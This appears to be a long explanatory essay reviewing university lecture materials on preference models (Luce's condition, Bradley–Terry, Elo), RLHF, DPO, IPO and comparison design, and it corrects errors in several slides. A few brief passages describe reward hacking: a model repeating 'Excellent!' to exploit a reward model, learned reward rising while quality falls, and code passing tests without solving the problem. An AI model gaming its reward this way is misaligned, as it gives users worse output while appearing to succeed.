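In 2023, Koyejo partly answered such problems by saying that a modeller can always add more context. But the added context has to affect some options more than others, and in one of the Stanford book's examples it doesn't. In its slides on whose preferences matter, Stanford models a reviewer choosing among conference papers, with a utility that falls as the reviewer's workload grows. The penalty is the workload times a constant, which is the same for every paper and cancels whenever the reviewer compares two. The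 model therefore still satisfies Luce's condition, contrary to what Stanford claims on the slide. The penalty would change how often a reviewer turns down a paper altogether. To change which paper they prefer, it would have to depend on the paper, for example by growing faster for longer ones.

Pairwise comparisons can hide the bus problem completely. In the original city, half the commuters prefer the car to either bus, and bus riders split evenly between the colours, as do drivers if someone makes them choose. Every pair comes out at 50:50, exactly as in a city where everyone is indifferent between all three, so you couldn't distinguish the two cities from pooled pairwise choices, however many you collected.

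Rankings of three options would distinguish the two cities. In the divided city, drivers put the car first and bus riders put it last, so it never comes second. In the indifferent city, it comes second a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, object that Luce's condition reduces everyone's preferences to one universal utility function. Correlations between options become visible when many people rank three of them, as MIT News explains in *When predicting preferences it pays to consider power of three*.

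The book's front page calls Luce's condition a central theme of chapter 1 and differences across the population a key limitation. Stanford marks the chapter's "Beyond Bradley–Terry" sections as optional, but they are probably among the most worth reading for anyone who plans to collect more than pairwise comparisons.

### Paraphrases are blue buses

Text is full of near-duplicates. Xu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot guessing someone's favourite pet from "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to the options shouldn't make anyone less likely to pick "dog", but a logit model that gives each word equal weight lowers the share for "dog" from a half to a third.

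They work out the effect on training using a population of two types, each of which likes one category of message and is indifferent among messages within it. Suppose 60% of people like category 1 and 40% like category 2, and every menu has two messages from category 1 and one from category 2. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model that fits these shares scores the minority's message higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the menu had one message from each category, the majority's message would score higher by about 0.41.

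They also prove a general result. Let q be the share of category 1 among the messages that the starting model writes, and let n be the number of messages on each menu. With enough data, the reward model favours category 2 whenever the share of people who prefer category 1 is below

(q − q^n) / (1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n)

This is the average share of category 1 on menus that include both categories. A category loses when its average share of these menus is larger than the share of choices it wins. For pairs, the expression is always one half, so the category the majority prefers wins. If q is 0.8, as in the simulations, the threshold is 60% for menus of three and about 66% for menus of four. The simulated majority of 60% is therefore exactly at the threshold with three messages and loses with four. This is awkward for developers because the preferred category is most at risk of losing when the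 starting model already writes mostly what people like.

In the simulations with larger menus, both RLHF and DPO end up producing almost only the minority's messages. The result is this extreme partly because, in this setup, the reward gains weight relative to the reference-policy penalty as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the model would lean towards the minority's messages by an amount that depends on β.

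Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the annotator, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. They then trained it on 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The annotator still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

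As with the buses, three GPT-4 answers that split 70% equally get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 answer. The paper's own example gets the direction of the effect wrong. In it, an annotator picks the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and the paper claims that under Luce's condition, adding two more informative answers would raise this probability to 2/3. It would actually fall to 2/11. A logit model gives 2/3 for the pair when it is fitted to data in which the concise answer wins 2/5 of the time against three informative answers.

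The experiment used one question, a simulated annotator and deliberately lopsided menus, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. But it does confirm that the mistake shown in the algebra also occurs in a neural network with access to the full text. There is also evidence that people break the condition outside thought experiments. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have detected violations in many kinds of choice data, and extends the search to judgments of which item most resembles a target.

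Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice from a larger menu into pairs and counting the winner as beating each of the other answers, though they warn that this may have flaws of its own. It wouldn't help in their experiment. When the GPT-3.5 answer wins, it beats three GPT-4 answers, but when a GPT-4 answer wins, it beats only one GPT-3.5 answer. Over 100 menus, GPT-3.5 gets 90 pairwise wins and GPT-4 gets 70. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would fix the count, because everyone who wants an informative answer would then put all three GPT-4 answers above the concise one.

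Two less common training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model to write each kind of message as often as people prefer it, using a message's probability as its score. If people prefer a category 1 message to a category 2 message by 60 to 40, each category 1 message ends up 1.5 times as likely as each category 2 message. But if category 1 has 10 possible messages and category 2 has 100, the model will write category 1 only 13% of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration has the same problem. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are far more possible thousand-word answers than ten-word ones.

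Standard RLHF mostly avoids this problem because its data consists of pairs, but that protection is lost if the data format changes. People may change the format without thinking of it as a change of method. For example, Xu and colleagues mention tools that offer a customer service agent several draft replies and learn from the one the agent sends. A related problem remains even with pairs, because a dataset can contain far more of one type of answer than another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) aim to make RLHF work well despite this imbalance.

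### Fitting the utilities

Fitting starts with the likelihood, the probability the model gives all the choices people made. If three of four readers choose reply A over reply B, and the model gives that choice probability p, the likelihood is p³(1 − p). It is highest at p = 3/4, which means a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. With many replies, the software maximises the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum.

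Stanford's slides on learning explain how to update a reply's utility. Each of the reply's comparisons contributes its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the probability of a win that the model predicted. The sum gives the direction in which to move the utility. Reply A above has three wins that contribute 0.25 each and one loss that contributes −0.75, so the sum is zero and its utility doesn't change.

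Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the data can't determine the overall level of the utilities. Zermelo dealt with this by making the players' strengths add up to a constant. Glickman explains that the modern convention is to make the utilities sum to zero. The data can't determine the scale either, because doubling all the utilities and all the noise would change no choices. Using standard Gumbel noise sets the scale.

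The missing constant is a bigger problem in a reward model because annotators normally compare two replies to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every reply to one prompt only therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. If a poem scores 4 and a tax answer scores 2, the scores may not show which reply is better. Any connection between the two scores comes from how the network generalises.

The best utilities can also be infinite. If all four readers choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between A and B widens, so the fitting never converges. Glickman gives Lester Ford's 1957 condition for a unique solution: however you split the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. The slides omit this condition. The log-likelihood is concave, meaning it has no false peaks, whether or not comparisons connect all the items, though the slides present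 connection as a condition for concavity. Connecting the items puts their utilities on one scale but doesn't guarantee that they are finite, since A and B are connected in the four-reader example.

A penalty on large utilities solves this problem. The slides subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squared utilities, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that utilities follow a bell curve centered on zero. With λ = 1, four wins out of four produce a gap of about 1.5 and a predicted win rate of 81%, which seems reasonable given only four readers.

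The slides use Bayesian estimation by random sampling to measure how uncertain the utilities are. The algorithm proposes a small change to one utility, always accepts it if it makes the data and prior assumptions jointly more probable, and otherwise accepts it only sometimes. Over many steps, the values it visits show the range of plausible utilities. This takes a lot of computation with large datasets. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternative of deriving the uncertainty mathematically, with emphasis on cases where the numbers of items and comparisons both grow without limit.

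No method can predict every choice, because choices are noisy. If two replies differ in utility by 1, even someone who knows the true utilities will predict the choice correctly only 73% of the time.

### Elo as a running update

The Elo system fits the same model one game at a time. After each comparison, the update is

new utility = old utility + η × (result − predicted probability)

and the loser gives up exactly what the winner gains. Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and two replies are 1 apart. If the favourite wins, as the model expected with 73% probability, each utility moves by 0.027. If the underdog wins, each moves by 0.073.

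This is stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which climbs towards the maximum using the slope from one observation at a time. If η shrinks at a suitable rate, the ratings converge to the values a full fit would give. A constant η keeps them fluctuating but lets them follow a player who improves. Glickman reports that Elo designed his system to handle changing abilities and to keep the calculations simple for large numbers of players.

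The slides list the video game rating system TrueSkill as an application of Elo. But unlike Elo, TrueSkill tracks the uncertainty in each player's skill estimate, and the TrueSkill paper in the slides' reference list has "A Bayesian Skill Rating System" in its title.

The slides also test the full fit, Bayesian sampling and Elo on 200 simulated comparisons among 50 replies, with 10% of the labels wrong. All three recover utilities that correlate with the true ones. The simulation gives each reply a single true utility, so the test is a useful check on the code but doesn't show whether real readers' choices also follow a single utility per reply.

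### What a Gaussian process adds

To score replies that nobody has judged, the modeller has to make utility a function of a reply's features. The simplest choice is a weighted sum. A Gaussian process also allows nonlinear functions. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined mainly by a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Before seeing any data, the modeller assumes only that similar replies have similar utilities. Each comparison then also updates the estimates for similar replies, while uncertainty stays high for replies unlike any that have been compared. The modeller can use this uncertainty to decide which comparison to request next.

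Combining a Gaussian process with the logistic formula for comparisons doesn't give another Gaussian process, so the slides use the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable utilities and fits a bell curve around them, with a width set by the curvature at that point. Each step of the search for those utilities takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct replies, so doubling that number makes each step take eight times as long.

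The slides' definition of the curvature matrix W will cause a problem for anyone who codes directly from it. The slides make W diagonal, with one entry p(1 − p) per comparison, but add it to a matrix with one row per reply, so the sizes may not match. Each comparison involves two replies, so it should add p(1 − p) to each reply's diagonal entry and subtract the same amount from the two entries that link them. Leaving out the linking entries would treat a comparison as evidence about each reply's absolute level, which it can't provide.

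### Other open notes

Other free materials mostly present these models as tools for measurement. UCL's *Supervised Scale Measurement I* quickly reviews logistic regression, then introduces Bradley–Terry under the heading "Competition as Measurement". It is an easier start for a student with little background. Stanford University's *Models*, a chapter from a separate textbook on measuring AI systems, covers Rasch, factor models, Elo and Bradley–Terry. It goes further into measurement theory and discusses when response data can show that a trait has a numerical scale.

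The preference book is better on what choice models assume about the people choosing, and its emphasis on Luce's condition is the best reason to start with it. It is weaker on the details of fitting. A student could fill most of that gap with Glickman's ten-page note, which properly states the condition for a unique solution, and then read Xu and colleagues before collecting choices among more than two replies.

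## RLHF and DPO as taught in reinforcement learning and language courses

Single lectures on RLHF usually spend much longer on how a reward model's scores for replies are used to change the language model than on where those scores come from. Most of these lectures derive DPO in the same few lines.

Four open slide decks from Stanford cover RLHF. *Lecture 7* (Yang, 2026) comes from the winter 2026 edition of CS224N, a language processing course, and *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026) comes from that spring's CS224R, a reinforcement learning course. *Policy Gradients and Imitation learning* (Brunskill, 2026) was scheduled for 2 February 2026 in CS234, an introduction to reinforcement learning. *Learning from Human Preferences* (Yang), from CS329X, has no year on its slides but cites a 2025 paper. UC Berkeley's *Post-training* (2026) comes from CS288, a language course held in spring.

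The Stanford decks have a common source. Sharma credits the CS224N slides on the first page, as in the previous year's lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2025). Brunskill borrows a block of slides from an older CS224N lecture by Tatsu Hashimoto. All four decks use the same example, a news report about an earthquake near San Francisco with three competing summaries. Pore's *RLHF* (2026), a lecture given on 11 March at the University of Toronto Mississauga, follows Brunskill's order and repeats some of the slides word for word. The lectures' agreement is therefore weak evidence that theirs is the best way to teach the subject.

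### From scores to a better model

Policy gradient methods improve a model's replies by adjusting its probability of writing each one, which changes smoothly. They don't adjust the words directly because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

The average reward is the sum, over all possible replies s, of the reward R(s) times the probability p(s). Yang and Sharma both rewrite its gradient using the fact that the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The result is

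gradient of average reward = average of R(s) × gradient of log p(s)

The average on the right is over the model's own replies, so developers can estimate it by sampling a few. Each sampled reply becomes more likely in proportion to its score. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

In Yang's example, a good summary of the earthquake story scores 8.0, and one about the Bay Area's weather scores 1.2. Both scores are positive, so REINFORCE makes both summaries more likely, and a small sample containing only the bad one will make the model worse. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score of 4.6, so that the good summary counts as +3.4 and the bad one as −3.4. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes each estimate less noisy. Yang lists high variance among REINFORCE's problems but doesn't work through baselines, while Brunskill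 opens the lecture with a quiz that includes them.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores each reply by how much better it was than expected and limits how far one update can go. With a clip range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good reply's probability once the model is 20% more likely to write it than before the update. Yang covers this in one slide and refers students to CS234 for the details. Another slide introduces GRPO, a later method that samples a group of replies to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so there is no need to train a second network to predict the baseline.

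PPO's clip is easy to confuse with the penalty for straying from the reference policy. The clip discourages large changes from the model's previous version, but many small updates can still move the model far from its starting point. The penalty discourages that drift because it is always measured against the starting point.

### The penalty and its exact solution

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model writes reply y, and π_ref(y) the same for the reference policy. RLHF maximises

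average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both averages are over replies from the trained model. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible reply, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal model starts from the reference policy and multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

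Yang and Sharma state this solution without proving it, but the proof takes only two lines. It relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging the solution gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

and putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

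Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two replies, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better reply gets a weight of 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and the other gets 0.5, so the trained model writes the better one 88% of the time. With β = 5, it would do so only 55% of the time. If the reference policy instead wrote the better reply 1% of the time, training with β = 0.5 would raise that to only 7%.

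The same formula shows what the penalty protects against. UC Berkeley's example of a "cheat code" is a model that repeats "Excellent!" a hundred times because the reward model gives the word a high score. Suppose that string scores 10 while every normal reply scores 1, and that the reference policy writes it once in a billion replies. With β = 1, the ideal policy would write it less than once in 100,000 replies. With β = 0.5 it would write it 6% of the time, and with β = 0.25 almost always. A penalty that seems safe can therefore fail after a modest change in β or a similar change in the scale of the rewards.

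The InstructGPT paper adds another term to keep the model good at predicting ordinary pretraining text, because preference training had made it worse at some standard language tasks. UC Berkeley's slide puts a minus sign before this term, but it should be a plus, since maximising the formula as printed would make the model worse at predicting that text.

### How DPO removes the reward model

The solution can't be used directly because it requires Z, a sum over all possible replies, which has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 pieces each. Brunskill identifies this sum as the obstacle.

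DPO avoids this problem by using the rearranged equation, which expresses a reply's reward in terms of the policy. Any language model that gives every reply some probability is the optimal policy for some reward, namely β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), up to an added constant. Developers can therefore treat the model they are training as a reward model too.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for each and cancels. If w is the reply the annotator preferred and l the other one, the model's predicted probability of that choice is the logistic function of

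β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))]

DPO trains the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

The earlier example can be used to check the result. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. Once the model writes the two replies 88% and 12% of the time, the logarithms of the ratios are about 0.57 and −1.43. Multiplying their difference of about 2 by β = 0.5 gives 1, and the logistic function of 1 is 73%. This is how often readers would choose the better reply if its utility were 1 higher, so training has reached the same policy as RLHF without fitting a separate reward model.

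Students often find this suspicious, and Sharma asks, "How is this possible?" It is possible because the annotators' choices are the only outside information in RLHF too. The reward model just stores them in a form that the reinforcement learning step can use.

In an introductory AI course at the University of Washington, the RLHF slide leaves the KL penalty out of the objective and mentions it only in a footnote about "quality degradation". The DPO slide that follows then defines the reward using β and the reference policy, neither of which appeared in that objective. A lecturer with ten minutes would do better to keep the penalty and drop PPO, since the DPO derivation needs the penalty but not PPO.

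### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If no set of utilities fits their choices, DPO still finds the closest fit, but the derivation's interpretation of the result no longer holds.

It also assumes that one utility serves everyone. Suppose 73% of readers always prefer the sympathetic reply to the nervous presenter and 27% always prefer the brisk one. Their pooled comparisons look the same as those from readers who all value the sympathetic reply 1 unit more but sometimes choose the brisk one. If the two replies start out equally likely and β = 0.5, DPO raises the sympathetic reply's probability to 88% in both cases.

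The data must also cover the replies the model might write. In *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Sharma's lecture, Liu warns that DPO depends strongly on this coverage and on the choice of reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less likely. If both replies start at 10% and training moves the preferred one to 5% and the other to 1%, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37 with β = 0.5. The model now assigns another 14 percentage points of probability to replies that no annotator has compared, and the loss doesn't measure their quality.

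RLHF also scores new replies during training, but the scores are least trustworthy for replies unlike those in the data. The more reliable remedy for either method is to collect new comparisons of the model's current replies. DPO can be repeated with each new set, and UC Berkeley notes that Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds of fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO.

The two methods may also differ in how well they generalise. The outline of Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* includes a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues on the limited generalisation of DPO's implicit reward. The derivation can't settle this question because it describes the best possible policy, not what a network learns from a finite dataset.

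### When everyone prefers the same reply

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) identifies a more specific problem. If every annotator prefers reply A to reply B, as when all four readers chose the same reply, the fitted difference in utility becomes infinite. This difference outweighs any finite penalty, so DPO's ideal policy never produces B, no matter how large β is or how often the reference policy produced it.

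This matters in practice because datasets often have only one label per pair, so a 51–49 preference can look the same as a unanimous one.

Their remedy, IPO, changes the training objective. In RLHF and DPO, the reward amounts to the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit, whereas IPO uses the probability, which can't exceed 1. IPO's loss is the squared difference between DPO's gap in log-ratios (before multiplying by β) and a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ is IPO's symbol for the penalty weight. Widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss a little, but it raises IPO's loss once the gap exceeds the target.

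The table shows how often the ideal policy writes the better of two replies that were equally likely at the start.

| Annotators who prefer it | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 64% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 71% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Under DPO, a tenfold increase in β has a large effect unless the annotators are unanimous, in which case it has none. IPO stays close to the reference policy at every level of agreement, but its results are nearly the same for 95% agreement as for complete agreement. That could be a drawback if the last few percent reflect how dangerous the worse reply is.

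The argument is mathematically correct, but it is less clear how much it matters for language models. Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems with three possible actions. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't fit every pair separately, and developers usually stop training long before the gaps become enormous. RLHF is less exposed to the problem because its reward model normally gives finite scores after limited training. Still, students taught that β controls the distance from the reference policy should know when it doesn't. Yang mentions IPO only by name, in a list of newer variants.

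### How the lectures spend their time

Yang's 75-minute plan for CS224N allots 15 minutes to instruction tuning, 20 to RLHF, 25 to DPO, and 5 each to InstructGPT, the limits of reward models and the source of the data. In CS329X, Yang starts with 5 minutes on other kinds of feedback, such as edits, written comments and eye tracking, and gives RLHF and "DPO + many others" 15 minutes each.

The table covers the points on which the five decks differ most.

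| Lecture | DPO | Bradley–Terry | Choosing what to ask | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, CS224N | Derived | Name and date | No | Annotator bias |
| Sharma, CS224R | Derived | Name and date | No | No |
| Brunskill, CS234 | Derived | Presented as one possible assumption | Yes | Points to social choice |
| Yang, CS329X | Derived | Name and date | No | Homework on personal preferences |
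| UC Berkeley, CS288 | Formula only | Formula without the name | Listed as a research question | Asks whose values count |

None of these lectures derives Bradley–Terry from noise in people's judgments or from Luce's condition, though an undated Princeton lecture connects it to chess ratings, which gives students a familiar example. Stanford's CS329H teaches choice models before RLHF, so its students should know what Bradley–Terry assumes before they use it as a loss.

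Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is taking up more course time. Stanford's CS336, where students build a language model from scratch, covered instruction tuning and RLHF in one session on 18 May 2026 and spent a whole session on verifiable rewards two days later. The last assignment requires students to train a model to solve mathematics problems, while DPO is in an optional second part. The lectures are on YouTube, and people following at home can rent a suitable processor for about $5 to $7.50 an hour. *Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Park, 2026), a Georgia Tech lecture on 15 April, lists verifiable rewards and feedback from AI systems after DPO on its agenda.

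Sharma presents verifiable rewards as an answer to unreliable reward models and says problems with such rewards are "not easy to hack". This is truer of mathematics with a single numerical answer than of code, where a program can pass the tests without solving the problem. Sharma also notes that not everything can be made verifiable, and Liu gives tone, judgment and writing quality as examples.

Some of the recycled slides are out of date. Yang's 2026 deck still includes the claim that open-source language models "now almost all just use DPO", but the next slide introduces GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

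### What the lectures use as evidence

Yang and Brunskill both tell students to test the reward model on held-out human judgments before optimising against it. Both cite Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation, in which a large enough reward model with enough data came close to the accuracy of a single human. Yang also uses that work to show over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the summaries gets worse.

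On the choice of algorithm, Yang and Brunskill both cite a 2023 comparison by Dubois and colleagues. PPO and best-of-n both worked in that comparison. Best-of-n generates several replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so the result helps students separate the benefit of having a reward model from the benefit of reinforcement learning. The comparison used GPT-4 in place of human judges, so the result may partly reflect that model's preferences.

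Brunskill includes an experiment that compares how much reward DPO and PPO gain for a given distance from the reference policy. The task was to write positive film reviews with a small language model, GPT-2 XL. The researchers used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and generated the preferences from it. They could therefore measure the true reward exactly, which is never possible with people. But this setup also guarantees that a single utility lies behind all the comparisons, so the experiment can't test that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail with real annotators.

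### Two ways into the subject

Language courses introduce RLHF as a fix for problems with instruction tuning. Yang gives two reasons why training on human-written answers isn't enough. First, some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no single right answer. Second, next-word prediction treats all wrong words alike, so replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" in "Avatar is a fantasy TV show" counts as just as wrong as replacing it with "musical". Sharma adds that the people who write the answers don't always write good ones.

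Brunskill introduces preferences through robotics and control problems in which nobody has specified a reward. A learner can copy an expert instead, but small mistakes accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, a learner whose errors are independent makes one mistake on average. If the first mistake leads to situations the expert never demonstrated, and the learner keeps failing there, Brunskill roughly calculates about 50 mistakes. An algorithm called DAGGER solves this by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, which takes much of the expert's time.

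Another option is to infer the reward from the expert's behaviour. In a quiz, Brunskill asks how many rewards would make a given expert's behaviour optimal. There are infinitely many, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. She then presents comparisons as a possible "sweet spot" between constant teaching and demonstrations alone. The simulated backflip from the 2017 experiments needed only 900 bits of feedback, and a comparison provides at most one bit.

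This route makes it clearer what a comparison contributes. It also changes the mathematics. A robot's clip consists of many steps, and Brunskill applies Bradley–Terry to the sum of their rewards, so the learner has to infer which steps made one clip better. In the language lectures, each reply gets a single score, so students don't meet that problem while fitting the reward model.

Brunskill also covers two subjects that the language lectures omit. One slide shows a robot that chooses which comparisons to ask for, and another defines three kinds of winner among options that people compare in pairs. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, and a Copeland winner has the best record of wins minus losses. The slide defines the Borda winner incorrectly. It gives an option one point for each rival it beats more than half the time, which always picks the Copeland winner. A real Borda score averages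 how often the option beats each rival. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Copeland winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average is 72% and A's is 51%. The definitions come just after Bradley–Terry, under which the three methods always agree, so students could easily wonder why anyone needs all three.

A reinforcement learning course can take a different route. Sharma's lecture belongs to such a course but follows the language version, and students would hear much the same account in CS224N. In CS234, the slides on language models come last, and the plan for the day is "RLHF and maybe DPO". With a midterm two days later, DPO was apparently the topic to cut if time ran short. The University of Washington's reinforcement learning course covered both approaches in autumn 2025, with separate sessions on language models, on inferring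 rewards from behaviour and on robots that learn from human feedback.

### Whose preferences the lectures mention

UC Berkeley's lecture addresses the question most directly, under the heading "Who is InstructGPT aligning to?" The answer is a team of about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons. The lecture explains that the result reflects this particular group's values, and ends by describing preference as "inherently subjective and ill-defined". It doesn't connect either point to the formula, which still assigns each reply one score.

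Yang spends the last five minutes of the CS224N lecture on the people who label the data, many of them low-paid workers overseas, and on the biases a model can pick up. In one example, a public reward model scores the sentence "I am from {country}" differently depending on the country, a bias that can arise without any annotator intending it.

Students may learn more about the assumption that one utility serves everyone from the homework in Yang's CS329X course than from any of the slides. They label their own preferences and then personalise a language model to them. With only one annotator, the assumption is about as safe as it can be. An instructor could pool the whole class's labels, train another model on them, and ask each student which of the two models they would rather use.

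## Elicitation: which questions to ask, and of whom

A developer who can afford 1,000 comparisons has to choose which ones to collect. Stanford's CS329H teaches a theory for making that choice, taken from the statistics of experiments. The goal is to measure preferences as precisely as possible for the money. Thompson sampling and similar methods are instead meant for systems that must serve people well while still learning their preferences.

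### What one comparison is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know the utility of a new reply, and can ask readers to compare it with any of several older replies of known utility. Fisher information measures how much one answer should tell about the new reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the new reply wins. Two effects combine to give this formula. If the new reply's utility rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much, so answers respond most strongly when the match is even. Answers are also noisiest then, because a win-or-loss result has variance p(1 − p). Fisher information is the square of the response divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p).

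An even comparison therefore carries 0.25 units of information, one that splits readers 90 to 10 carries 0.09, and one that splits them 99 to 1 carries about 0.01. Information from independent answers adds up, so it takes nearly three 90/10 comparisons, or about 25 at 99/1, to match one even comparison. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't fall below 1 divided by the total information, so its standard error is at least 0.2 after 100 even comparisons and at least 0.33 after 100 comparisons at 90/10.

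It is therefore best to compare the new reply with an older reply of equal utility. The developer doesn't know at the start which one that is, so they guess, ask for a comparison, update the estimate and ask again. Adaptive exams work the same way, giving harder questions to students who answer correctly.

Stanford's slides on elicitation have a mistake in the formula for updating a new reply's estimated utility. The formula takes each comparison's result minus its predicted probability, sums these differences, divides by the total information, and adds this to the current estimate. The total information includes a term for the prior on the utility, but the sum doesn't. If the reply wins its only comparison, the sum is always positive, so the estimate rises with every update and never converges. Subtracting the prior precision times the current estimate from the sum fixes this. With a prior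 variance of 1 and an opponent whose utility is zero, the estimate then converges to about 0.4.

### Replies that differ in several ways

A factor model gives each reply a score, and each reader a weight, for every quality. Let x be the list of differences between two replies' scores. For the warmth and brevity of the sympathetic and brisk replies, x is (1, −1). A reader's choice between these replies depends only on their warmth weight minus their brevity weight. A reader with weights of 2 and 1 will therefore choose in the same way as a reader with weights of 5 and 4, and no number of repeats of this question can tell them apart.

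The information from each question is now a matrix, w x xᵀ, where w is p(1 − p) and x xᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries of x. The developer adds these matrices to the inverse of the prior covariance, then inverts the total to get Σ, which shows how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in the weights are related.

With several unknowns, "more information" can mean different things, and statisticians have three standard definitions:

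- An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights.
- A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, by maximising the determinant of the information matrix.
- An E-optimal design minimises the variance in the direction the developer knows least about.

The three can lead to different questions. Suppose a developer can ask 13 questions. Some pairs of replies differ only in warmth, by 2 points, and others differ only in brevity, by 1 point. Both weights start with a variance of 1, and every comparison looks like a 50/50 choice. A warmth question then adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the precision (1 divided by variance) of the warmth weight, while a brevity question adds only 0.25 to the precision of the brevity weight.

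| Design | Warmth questions | Brevity questions | Final variance, warmth | Final variance, brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 8 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| A-optimal | 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| E-optimal | 3 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The D-optimal design puts most of the budget where answers are most informative, while the E-optimal design uses most of it to make up for weak questions. D-optimality has the advantage of not depending on units, so measuring warmth out of 100 instead of 10 would change only the other two designs. E-optimality seems safer if a mistake about any one quality could do harm.

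### Why a repeated question is worth less

D-optimality also has a convenient formula. Asking one more question increases the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + w xᵀΣx)

The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the current estimate of the utility difference between the two replies. A question is therefore valuable when either answer is plausible and the developer doesn't yet know the difference well.

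With a prior variance of 1 and w = 0.25, the first question gains log(1.25), or 0.223, and reduces the variance to 1/1.25 = 0.8. Asking it a second time gains log(1.2), or 0.182, and asking it a third time gains 0.154. A question about an unrelated quality would still gain 0.223. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), who compare ways of picking pairs for reward models, point out that random sampling often yields such redundant comparisons when the budget is small.

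Developers usually send annotators a large batch of questions at once. The formula still works for batches because the reduction in variance depends on the question and the predicted probability, not on which answer the annotator prefers. A developer can pick the first pair, reduce the variance as if the annotator had already judged it, and pick the next. Taking the 100 pairs with the highest initial scores would be much worse, since many of them could be near-copies. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from pairs to longer lists of answers.

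The slides' summary of all this, "Measure where uncertainty is highest", is a little misleading. Truong's lecture on active learning, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness that it can't. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a reader picks reply A. If the reader is known to be indifferent, another answer provides no information. If the reader is equally likely to be someone who picks A 90% of the time or someone who picks it 10% of the time, one answer provides about 0.53 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1.

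That figure comes from a criterion called information gain, or BALD. It takes the entropy of the predicted answer (1 bit for an even prediction) and subtracts the entropy that would remain if the developer knew the reader's preferences (0.47 bits for a 90/10 choice). It favours questions whose answers the model can't predict but the person can give clearly.

### Robot trajectories

Truong's main example comes from 2017 work by Sadigh and colleagues on teaching a simulated car to drive. A person watches two short drives and picks the better one. The reward for a drive is a weighted sum of features, such as how well the car keeps to its lane, and the algorithm must find the weights.

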